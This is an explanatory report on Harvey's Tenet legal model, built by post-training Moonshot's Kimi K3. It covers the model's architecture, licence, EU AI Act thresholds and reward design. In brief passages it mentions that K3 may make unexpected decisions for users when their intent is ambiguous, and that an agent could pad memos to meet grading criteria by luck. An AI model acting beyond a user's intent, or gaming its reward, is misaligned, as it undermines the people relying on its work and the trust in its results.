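# Harvey's use of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for its legal AI model

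## What Harvey announced in August 2026

On 20 August 2026 Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments, presented a research preview of Harvey Tenet, which it called its first post-trained open-weight model. Harvey said it had built Tenet by training "a Kimi K3 base" further for long legal assignments, working with Fireworks AI, whose platform trains and runs open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 only the month before. Harvey had until then relied mainly on American models, and OpenAI was an early investor in the company, so its technical post quickly drew news coverage about the use of Chinese AI in the United States.

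Harvey announced its model in two posts, on 18 and 20 August 2026, so both dates in circulation are correct. The first post, on Tuesday 18 August, launched Harvey II, a new version of Harvey's product (Harvey, 2026). Its agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as file search and document editing) start with the documents, permissions and history of a client's matter already loaded. Towards the end of the post, Harvey introduced Tenet as its first model, "post-trained end-to-end for legal reasoning", but did not name the underlying model. By the following afternoon, Semafor had reported in *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) that Harvey built Tenet partly on Kimi K3. Harvey's blog index dates the second post, which gives the training method and test results, to Thursday 20 August.

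### Open weights, closed models and post-training

A language model consists of parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that its maker adjusts during training. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and charges customers to send text in and get text back, priced by the token, a fragment of a word. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download them, run them on hardware they choose and alter them, subject to the maker's licence. Some conditions in Kimi K3's licence are aimed at companies of Harvey's size.

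Post-training is further training of an existing model to change how it behaves or what it does well. Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's co-founder and president, gave an example of the kind of work involved in a June 2026 interview for Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*. One company is buying another, and a partner at the buyer's law firm passes on the "data room", the collection of the target's contracts, with a one-line request to look at it. The contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which can give a supplier rights when its customer changes hands. Most of these clauses are routine, but a few could damage the deal.

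With a closed model, Harvey can write better instructions and hope that the memo covers those few. With open weights, it can have the model attempt many such assignments, grade each memo against a checklist that lawyers wrote, and adjust the parameters to make the behavior that produced the better memos more likely. Harvey can keep the changed copy of the model.

### The two companies

Winston Weinberg, then a first-year associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Pereyra, a former research scientist at Meta and DeepMind, started Harvey in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that the two built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer legal questions from Reddit, showed the answers to attorneys, and then emailed it to OpenAI, including its general counsel. Weinberg told OpenAI that the attorneys would have sent 86 of 100 answers to a client without editing. OpenAI's startup fund then led Harvey's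 first investment round, according to *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution* recounts that the founders also got GPT-4 six months before ChatGPT appeared. The London firm Allen & Overy became their first customer and rolled the product out to 3,500 lawyers.

Investors have raised their valuation of the company at nearly every round. SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant* (2025) reports that the OpenAI fund was still investing in June 2025, alongside Alphabet's investment arm GV, at a $5 billion valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives valuations of $8 billion for December 2025 and $11 billion for March 2026. On 9 September, three weeks after Tenet, Harvey (2026) announced another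 $550 million in funding at a $15.5 billion valuation, led by the investment firms Diffusion and Lightspeed. Harvey did not name OpenAI among that round's investors.

Published counts of Harvey's customers are easy to confuse because the company was growing quickly and some outlets repeated old numbers. In late August 2026, 新智元 still gave the March figure of 1,300 institutions, which comes from The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*. The valuation in that article is slightly above Harvey's own. A day before 新智元's report, 钛媒体's Chinese business brief *全球估值最高的法律AI独角兽Harvey，基于Kimi K3推出自有模型Tenet* gave a count of more than 2,400. Weinberg's September figures appear in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, by the legal-technology journalist Bob Ambrogi (2026). Annual recurring revenue, in the table below, is current subscription income scaled up to a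 year.

| Date | Customers | Annual recurring revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | more than 330 | not given | SiliconANGLE |
| March 2026 | 1,300 | not given | The Next Web |
| June 2026 | 2,000 | more than $300 million | Sourcery |
| August 2026 | more than 2,400 | about $350 million | 钛媒体 |
| September 2026 | more than 3,000 | more than $400 million | Ambrogi |

Moonshot AI sells its models under the name Kimi. Its product site, Kimi (2026), offers a general assistant, a desktop agent, a coding agent and paid access to the models for developers. K3 is the latest in a line that begins on the site with Kimi K2. It is both a service that Moonshot sells and a set of files that other companies can build on. Moonshot also promotes Kimi for legal work. On 4 September it published a guide to using Kimi for contract review, due diligence and email follow-up, and presented Tenet there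 as an example of how a general model can adapt to a legal setting. Moonshot added that most legal teams are not deciding whether to train a model at all.

### How Harvey came back to training models

Harvey had tried to have its own model before. Early on, it worked with OpenAI to custom-train a model for case law. A lawyer could paste in a client's question and get a thorough answer that cited all its sources. But by mid-2025, general reasoning models were beating Harvey's fine-tuned legal model on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test of legal questions, according to Sacra's investor analysis *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* lists those models as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7. Harvey dropped the custom model and began sending each task to whichever outside model suited it, a practice called routing.

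Harvey had reasons beyond quality for using several suppliers. In *Why Harvey is multi-model by design*, published by Legal Support Network, Harvey argued that a customer who depends on one provider has no alternative when a technical, regulatory or geopolitical problem interrupts the service. Pereyra told Sourcery that relying on one provider also creates a problem specific to law firms. A firm that used only Anthropic's models could hardly represent OpenAI, because OpenAI would not let its confidential documents pass through a rival's system.

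Harvey says it began its open-weight work about six months before the August post. It wanted to get strong legal performance from open-weight models and to develop systems that law firms could use to build specialised models and, in Harvey's phrase, "own their intelligence". The public part of the programme started in the spring with the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), an open test of more than 1,200 long legal tasks that also serves as a template for training exercises.

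Several trials with outside partners followed. In May, Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* described post-training a fairly small model from Alibaba's Qwen family until it scored in the same range as leading closed models on LAB. In June, Fireworks AI trained Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 on records of LAB tasks. The trained model fully completed 15 of 100 tasks for $84, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 for $954. The same month, Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) described similar work on GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

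Tenet was the first such model that Harvey named and launched, but Harvey had experimented with Chinese weights before. All three of these trials started from Chinese models. In the August post, Harvey says it saw similar improvements across models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which has American open weights, but the models it describes training there come from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. General models may well overtake Tenet, as they overtook its predecessor in 2025, but Harvey moved from Kimi K2.6 to K3 within a few months and can plausibly repeat the training on whatever comes next.

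### Harvey's reasons

Price comes up most often. Pereyra told Sourcery that a single drafting request could cost $20 and a review of 100,000 contracts as much as $20,000. He said Harvey's monthly use had grown from about 1 trillion tokens in January to roughly 13 trillion in June. He argued that frontier models are large because they have to be good at everything, and that a system for due diligence probably doesn't need a trillion parameters. This argument fits Tenet less well than some of Harvey's other work, because K3, the model Tenet is based on, has 2.8 trillion parameters by 新智元's count. The model Harvey trained to search a firm's past matters has 27 billion. Tenet's savings have to come from cheaper tokens and from training the model to use fewer of them.

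In its May post, Harvey gave two further reasons. The first is that post-training can teach skills that legal work demands and general models still lack. The second, listed under "governance", is that a law firm can host an open-weight model inside its own secure cloud and inspect all of the model's reasoning, tool calls and intermediate decisions. A lawyer who is responsible for a memo can check this record, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

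Control of the weights also matters to Harvey commercially. At the Harvey II launch, the company promised to help organisations build models around their own work, so that two firms using the product would have different models. Other companies had the same idea. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +*, a trade-press report of 21 August, mentions Thomson Reuters's own open-weight model and an apparent attempt by the law firm Kirkland to train one on its data with Palantir's help.

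Harvey also faces competition from its suppliers. Anthropic has released legal plug-ins for Claude, and OpenAI has worked with law firms to customise ChatGPT for their lawyers, as The Next Web reported in September. OpenAI also hired the founder of Ironclad, a contract-management company, to lead its legal business, according to 新智元. In October, *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026), from the legal news site LawFuel, described the AI companies as Harvey's landlords, who now want their tenant's business too.

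It is harder to tell how far this drove the decision. Harvey did not include it among the reasons it gave in May or mention it in the August research post. 新智元 reports that Pereyra sees the model makers more as future competitors than as suppliers, but in June he was more relaxed about it. He compared them to cloud companies, which both host and compete with businesses such as Snowflake and Datadog, and said that Harvey wanted to work with all of them. The two views are compatible, since a company with a usable model of its own can keep buying from OpenAI and bargain harder.

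### What "adopts" means here

Harvey adopted Kimi K3 as the starting point for training one model, Tenet. It is less clear whether lawyers were using Tenet in August, because Harvey's two posts give different impressions. On 18 August Harvey wrote that it had relied on general-purpose models until now and that "today, that changes", which reads as though Tenet were already in use in the product. Two days later Harvey called Tenet a research preview, described the results as initial and said it still had to expand its computing capacity "so that we can bring our work from research to production". The second post deserves more weight because it is more specific and comes from the researchers, whereas the first is a product launch announcement.

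The September funding news did not say whether customers were using Tenet. Ambrogi reported that Weinberg called Tenet just the start and said the money would pay for compute and data for later generations. No announcement of a production release had surfaced by early December 2026, but Harvey could have rolled Tenet out gradually and recorded it only in its release notes, where it would be easy to miss. Sourcery reported that by June Harvey was already sending a growing share of its traffic to open-weight models, but did not name them.

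Much of the coverage went further. 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026) describes an American legal AI company abandoning US models for Kimi K3, and 新智元's headline describes OpenAI's "own son" defecting. Chen's *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, treats the move as evidence of a wider trend. English-language reports could also overstate the change. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* opens by claiming that Harvey had stopped renting the thing its business depends on. It later reports Pereyra's explanation that Harvey already routes tasks to whichever model suits them and that Tenet adds one more option.

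Harvey has continued to pay for other companies' models. In September it was still sending tasks to the cheapest model that could handle them well enough, The Next Web reported at the time of the funding round. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story published on 23 September, five weeks after the launch, describes how Harvey uses OpenAI's new model to analyse and draft legal documents. In it, Pereyra says the model takes in more context and returns better-organised documents. The story is marketing, so its praise is weak evidence of the model's quality, but it does show that Harvey was still an OpenAI customer.

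## Kimi K3 and the terms on which it may be used

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to paying users on 16 July 2026, at first only as a service. On 27 July it released the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Harvey launched Tenet, its legal model based on K3, 22 days later. K3 was, at that point, the strongest model anyone could download.

According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, works with images as well as text, and can take in about a million tokens at once, very roughly 750,000 English words. Moonshot had already post-trained the version it released. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how the company trained nine "teacher" models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort each, and then trained a single model on their outputs, a technique called distillation.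 Harvey therefore didn't have to teach K3 to use tools or persist through long tasks, and could concentrate on law.

### How a mixture of experts works

K3 is a stack of 93 layers. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which every layer updates in two stages. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the definition on page 3 of a term used on page 90. Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately. In a conventional "dense" model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its layers, it uses a pool of 896 smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

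*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walk through Moonshot's technical report and code, explains the routing. For each token, in each of those 92 layers, it works like this:

1. K3 compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which halves the data that has to travel between chips.
2. A small component called the router computes a score for each of the 896 experts and adds a correction to each score.
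3. The 16 experts with the highest totals process the compressed list. The other 880 do nothing for this token.
4. K3 combines the 16 results and expands them back to 7,168 numbers.
5. Two "shared" experts, which handle every token, process the uncompressed list, and K3 adds their output.
6. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and its own experts.

The corrections in step 2 spread the work evenly across the experts. Without them, a few experts would receive most of the tokens early in training, learn the most and then receive even more, while others would stop learning. Moonshot recalculates the corrections after each training batch, using the distribution of the scores, and freezes them when the model goes into use. Each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, and nobody assigns it a subject such as contract law. Further training on legal documents therefore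 mostly changes the experts that legal text activates.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token, as 104 billion. That is 3.7% of the total, although a token uses only 1.8% of the experts. The share of parameters is higher because every token also passes through other parts of the model, such as attention and the shared experts. According to the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The experts in all 92 layers therefore total about 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The 16 that a token uses in each layer total about 49 billion, and the parts that every token passes through contain the other 55 billion active parameters.

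K3's computation per token depends on its active parameters, and is about a twenty-seventh of what a dense model of the same size would require. Its memory requirement depends on its total parameters, because it may use any of its experts for the next token. Moonshot stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format, without which the download would be about 5.6 terabytes. Even so, it recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips with fast connections between them. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure. This weakens the argument Harvey made in May, about a much smaller model, that law firms can host open-weight models themselves.

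Long documents put a different strain on memory, because ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one and the model must keep a record of all of them. In 69 of K3's layers, Moonshot instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. Older information fades from the summary as new information comes in, so the summary can't reliably return an exact phrase from hundreds of pages back. The other 24 layers therefore keep a compressed version of the full record. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, that record takes up 27 kilobytes per token, or about 27 gigabytes for a million tokens of contracts. It would take up about 105 gigabytes if all 93 layers kept one.

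Moonshot also listed weaknesses at launch that matter for legal work. It had trained K3 mainly on long, hard tasks, and warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous. Output can also become very unstable if the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions) fails to pass K3's earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session. Harvey routes work among several suppliers' models, so it has to keep each task it gives K3 with that model from start to finish.

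### Price and standing

Moonshot conceded at launch that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also trailed them in independent tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models on its general index, well ahead of the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The table shows those scores alongside two legal tests from Moonshot's model card, Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and a test from Vals AI, another testing company.

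| Model | General index | Harvey's benchmark, criteria met | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 | 93.6% | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | 87.2% | 48.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.1 | 94.6% | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | 91.1% | 43.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.1 | 91.0% | 31.3 |

Before Harvey had trained it, K3 scored highest among the models in the table on Harvey's own benchmark. The score is the share of individual checklist items that a model's work satisfied. Satisfying every item on a task is far harder, and lawyers would care more about how often a model does that. The trained Kimi K2.6 had done so on only 15% of tasks. In legal research, K3 was about five points behind Fable 5.

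Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a comparison of two Chinese model launches, lists the equivalent prices as $10 and $50 for Fable 5 and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, and concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Running Artificial Analysis's full index cost $2,437 with K3, $5,631 with Fable 5 and $3,753 with Opus 4.8. K3's token prices were 30% of Fable 5's, but running the index with it cost 43% as much, which suggests that K3 used more tokens to do the same work. K3 was also slower, at 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Fable 5.

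Moonshot charged only $0.30 per million tokens for input text that its servers had recently processed and still held in memory. An agent working through a data room saves more at this rate because it resends much of the same material at every step.

Moonshot introduced a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The new model is cheaper than K3, at $2 and $10 per million tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. K3 scored 57 in July,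 so Artificial Analysis has probably moved to a harder version of its index, and the two scores should not be compared. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected K3.1 Pro to become the top open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights.

Evidence from actual use is less favorable to both models. Agent Arena, a ranking run by the company Arena, estimates how much better or worse a model does than average, using signals from real working sessions such as users' corrections, complaints and failed commands. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro has a net improvement of 5.1%, which places it first among open-weight models but only 13th overall. K3 had scored 0.9% and was below average on the reliability of its commands.

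K3.1 Pro and Tenet are both further-trained versions of K3, so Harvey can't add Moonshot's improvements to Tenet directly. It would have to repeat its legal training on the newer weights and check that the result beat the unmodified K3.1 Pro by enough to justify the work.

### The Kimi K3 License

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with one added condition about attribution. It wrote a new licence for K3 which, as Willison pointed out in July, drops the MIT name and restricts companies that sell access to models. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids "open source", which normally implies that anyone may resell the software.

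Under the licence's general grant, Moonshot AI allows anyone to use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell K3 free of charge. The grant explicitly covers fine-tuning and creating derivative works. The licence does not require a company to publish what it makes, so Harvey can train K3, keep the new weights private and charge for the result. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the copyright and permission notices. Moonshot supplies the model "as is" and gives no assurance against K3 or its output infringing other people's rights. A law firm that wants such an assurance for Tenet would have to get it from Harvey.

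Moonshot also sets conditions for large companies. One covers "Model as a Service", which Moonshot defines as giving a third party access to language-model inference (running a model) or fine-tuning in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". If a company runs such a business and its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 or a derivative. The definition excludes end-user products in which the model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses", as well as services that only relay requests to models hosted by someone else.

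The $20 million figure refers to the company's total revenue, however little of it comes from K3. Moonshot's terms also refer to language models in general, so a company that sold fine-tuning only on another model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, could still need an agreement before it used K3 in an unrelated product.

The other condition, the old one about attribution, applies to any product that uses K3 or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Its maker must display "Kimi K3" prominently on the user interface. Moonshot exempts internal use from both conditions, as long as no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. It also exempts use of K3 through its own products or through "certified inference partners" from both.

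### What Harvey would owe

In August, Harvey's recurring revenue was about $350 million a year, or $29 million a month. That was more than 17 times the yearly limit for Model as a Service and nearly one and a half times the monthly limit for attribution. No agreement between Harvey and Moonshot appears to be public, and neither company seems to have explained how the licence applies to Tenet. Any answer is therefore an inference from the licence's wording, and it depends on what Harvey does with the model.

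Harvey owes Moonshot nothing while it tests Tenet only among its own staff, because that is internal use. That exemption ends as soon as a customer receives a memo that Tenet generated, even in a free preview, because Moonshot does not treat giving customers access to outputs as internal use.

A finished legal assistant would probably not need the separate agreement, because Harvey's agents work inside a harness in a product for end users, and Moonshot excludes that kind of case. Without the exclusion, Harvey might count as a service operator, since lawyers control what goes into the assistant by typing requests and uploading documents. Harvey would have a weaker argument if it also sold direct access to Tenet for customers' own software.

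The same assistant probably would trigger the attribution duty. The threshold applies to a product's revenue in a given month, which is not quite the same as recurring revenue, and Harvey could argue that Tenet belongs to a separate, smaller product. That argument is hard to defend because Harvey presented Tenet in August as part of the platform that all its customers use. If the duty applies, naming K3 in a technical blog post is not enough, because Moonshot asks for the name to appear on the screen where lawyers work. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) examined what the equivalent clause for that model meant for Cursor, a maker of coding tools that built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's weights.

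Harvey's plan to help law firms build their own models is harder to fit within the exclusion. If a firm can choose documents, start a training run and get back a changed model, it has access to fine-tuning with control over the training data, which almost exactly matches Moonshot's definition of Model as a Service. Harvey could reply that its own engineers do the training and that the firm sees only a finished assistant. That argument would be stronger if Harvey also chose the examples, but the service appeals to firms because the model learns from their own work. A cautious lawyer would advise Harvey to sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling this service. Once Harvey counted as a Model as a Service business, it would need the agreement for every commercial use of K3, including the ordinary assistant.

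A law firm that ran its own copy of the trained weights would itself become a licensee. It could not rely on the internal-use exemption if it sent clients advice that the model had drafted. Many large firms earn more than $20 million a month, so on a literal reading they would also have to display "Kimi K3". Moonshot probably didn't have this case in mind, since legal advice has no user interface to display the name on.

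### Where Fireworks stands

Fireworks AI, Harvey's partner for Tenet, clearly offers Model as Service. Its *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* presents K3 as available from the first day for inference and training, on servers in the United States. TechNode (2026) reported on 30 July that Microsoft's Azure customers could also access K3 through Fireworks. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Fireworks has therefore very likely had to reach an agreement with Moonshot, though the two do not appear to have published any contract.

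Harvey might owe neither the agreement nor the attribution if Fireworks is a certified inference partner and Harvey runs Tenet on its servers. Fireworks AI's catalogue page, *Kimi K3*, advertises US-only servers for regulated industries and no retention of customers' data by default, but does not mention certification. Even if Fireworks is certified, the exemption may not cover Tenet, which is a derivative of K3, because Moonshot mentions both K3 and derivative works in the conditions but only K3 in the exemption. Moonshot may have meant to exempt modified copies on a partner's servers, since it would be odd to certify partners that also offer training and then leave out what customers train there, but the text does not make this clear.

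Harvey could also argue that the exclusion for relaying requests covers it, because Fireworks hosts the model and Harvey merely passes along its customers' requests. This argument fits a customer's use of unmodified K3 better than it fits Tenet, since Harvey changed Tenet's parameters itself.

Moonshot has a clear commercial reason for these terms, because without them anyone with enough chips could sell K3 without paying Moonshot, including the large clouds, where companies mostly buy models. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals with big US technology companies and has reportedly signed similar ones with smaller cloud platforms. The Chinese company Chinasoft International confirmed such an agreement in July without giving its terms. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers already offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison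 found that most of them charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. Hosts of open-weight models usually undercut one another, so the matching prices may mean that these providers were paying Moonshot a share. But K3 is also expensive to run and had been out for only a few hours, which could also explain the prices.

### When a modified model becomes a new one in EU law

Harvey also has to consider the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties that cover only the modification. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold for this is training that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.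 Below that threshold, Harvey would be a company that builds a product on Moonshot's model.

The threshold for Tenet can only be estimated, because Moonshot hasn't published how much text it trained K3 on, and NVIDIA lists the amount as undisclosed in its own catalogue entry for the model. A common rule of thumb, which *Limite 1B* (2026) uses to compare models, puts the number of arithmetic operations at

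C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. With N at 104 billion, every trillion tokens of training takes about 6.2 × 10²³ operations. K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, at about 16 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount for a model of this size.

Tenet has the same number of active parameters as K3, so their training compute can be compared by token count. To reach the threshold, Harvey would have to train on roughly a third as many tokens as Moonshot did. If Moonshot used 16 trillion, that is a little over 5 trillion, or about 40% of the tokens Harvey's entire business used in June. Generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning also takes computing, but not enough to change the conclusion.

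The Act also allows a company to calculate the number of training operations from its hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by further training of existing ones, multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. An Nvidia B200 chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30% is a conservative figure for the fraction achieved. To reach a third of 10²⁵ operations in the 22 days between the release of the weights and the launch of Tenet, Harvey would have needed about 2,600 of these chips running continuously. The larger of the two main models in *Thomson* took 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about a seventh as many. Harvey may have had the weights early through Fireworks, but even with twice the time it would have needed about 1,300 chips. Tenet is very probably well below the threshold.

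If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computing went into training the original model, the Commission's guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it does not. These fixed thresholds should not apply to Harvey, because K3's active parameter count is public and a rough estimate is easy. Harvey might well have passed the lower one, which about 26 B200 chips could reach in 22 days. But that threshold would be right only if Moonshot had trained K3 on about 160 billion tokens, around a hundredth of any realistic amount.

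Other companies that build on Moonshot's models have used much more computing than this. Digital Applied cites a March 2026 disclosure by Cursor's Lee Robinson that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Cursor's model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. By those figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, or nine times the EU's threshold.

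## How Harvey trained Kimi K3 for legal work

Harvey trained Tenet with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on how its attempts are graded. Harvey supplied the tasks and the grading scheme, and Fireworks AI ran the systems that generated the model's attempts and updated its weights.

### One assignment from request to grade

Harvey's training tasks have the same structure as those in LAB, its public benchmark. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a LAB task that closely resembles the data-room example Pereyra gave Sourcery. A client plans to buy all of Crestview Software Solutions, a fictional company, for $458 million. A partner wants a draft memo for the deal team and the board that identifies which contracts the sale would disturb, how serious each problem is and what to do about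 it. Requests like this average about 50 words, so the agent has to work out most of the assignment.

The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that holds the client's files and some tools for searching, reading and drafting. For LAB tasks, Vals AI (2026) gives agents six tools. The Crestview data room contains eight important contracts among other material that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent searches, opens files, compares clauses and writes. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet's rollouts (complete attempts at a task) each took more than 50 turns and generated more than 100,000 tokens, and Harvey says that one rollout can exceed 1,000 turns. The rollout ends when the agent saves its finished documents to disk.

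A grader then checks the documents against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Harvey's rubrics average 50 criteria, and the largest have hundreds. The Crestview rubric has 57, covering nine legal problems that the task's designers planted in the files. Each problem has four to nine criteria, for the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the memo states that an exclusive licence from a company called Pinnacle becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. Others require work across the whole data room, such as adding up the total exposure or reconciling contracts that define "change of control" differently.

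*Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a contract negotiation task in which the other side has returned a services agreement with new edits, including a 50% early-termination fee. The agent has the earlier drafts, emails that record past concessions, and a playbook of positions the company allows. It has to produce a new marked-up draft and an internal list of open issues. The rubric also tests whether the agent recognizes the limits of its authority, because a human should decide some points.

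### Who made the 1,750 tasks

Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 of these environments, each with its own request, files and rubric. The public part of LAB is almost exactly that size, with 1,250 tasks released in May and 500 contracting tasks added in June. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* lists 1,749. Harvey says only that the training environments were similar to those in LAB, but the matching numbers suggest that they were largely the same tasks. If so, anyone can read most of Tenet's training tasks, because Harvey published the files and rubrics under the MIT licence. Harvey tested Tenet on a separate, private hold-out set, but training on the public tasks could still help the model on that set by teaching it how Harvey's designers plant problems and word their criteria.

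Harvey trained the model on synthetic data, publicly available legal data and work by human experts, but has not published the proportions. The Next Web reports that Harvey's staff lawyers and others hired through the data companies Mercor and Snorkel created mock disputes and case files, then graded how well models reasoned through them. Harvey says Mercor's experts also reviewed and fixed synthetic documents, and that this work made training at such a scale possible.

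Harvey says it used no customer data in any of its post-training, though this has not been independently confirmed. The claim is consistent with Mercor's statement that Harvey built LAB from real client matters, because those matters probably supplied the types of assignment, and Harvey and its contractors then made up the contents. According to Grupen and colleagues, practising lawyers broke down matters they had handled into the jobs an associate would typically get. Harvey also built a system for generating documents and scenarios, and the Crestview deal is fictional.

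### The reward

Harvey combines the grader's verdicts into a single number for each rollout. It describes the parts in words, which translate roughly into

R = w₁ × (criteria met ÷ criteria in the rubric) + w₂ × (legal issues solved) + b × P − c × L.

P is 1 if the work meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. L is the length of the finished documents compared with other attempts at the same task. The weights w₁, w₂, b and c set how much each part counts. Harvey has not published their values, though it calls the length term small. Fireworks AI promised a later technical write-up covering the reward's design.

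Two memos can score the same on one of the first two terms and differently on the other. Suppose two Crestview memos each miss three of the 57 criteria, so both meet 94.7%. If the first memo's misses all concern one contract issue and the second's fall under three, the first solves eight of the nine issues and the second only six. A partner could fix the first memo more easily. This example assumes that an issue counts as solved only when all its criteria pass, which Harvey does not specify.

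In Harvey's earlier work, *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the trained GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of criteria but fully completed only 12.6% of tasks. Fixing the last mistake on a 50-criterion task raises the share of criteria met by just two percentage points, so the bonus for a perfect score increases the reward for that correction.

If training rewarded only perfect work, most attempts would earn nothing. Before training, K3 completed about 11% of LAB's hold-out tasks. At that rate, at least 40% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would have nothing to learn from them. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes a mild version of this effect when K3 was trained on two toy problems. In about ten training steps, K3 mastered an arithmetic puzzle that gave partial credit. Its score on a grid game that rewarded only reaching the goal was noisier and took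 longer to start rising.

The length term discourages padding. Without it, an agent could raise its score by listing every conceivable risk and meeting more criteria by luck. Harvey says it also rewarded efficient reasoning and tool use by preferring attempts that used fewer tokens for equally good results. This is a separate goal, since an agent can write a short memo after a very long search. Harvey does not explain how it measured this efficiency.

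### A model as grader

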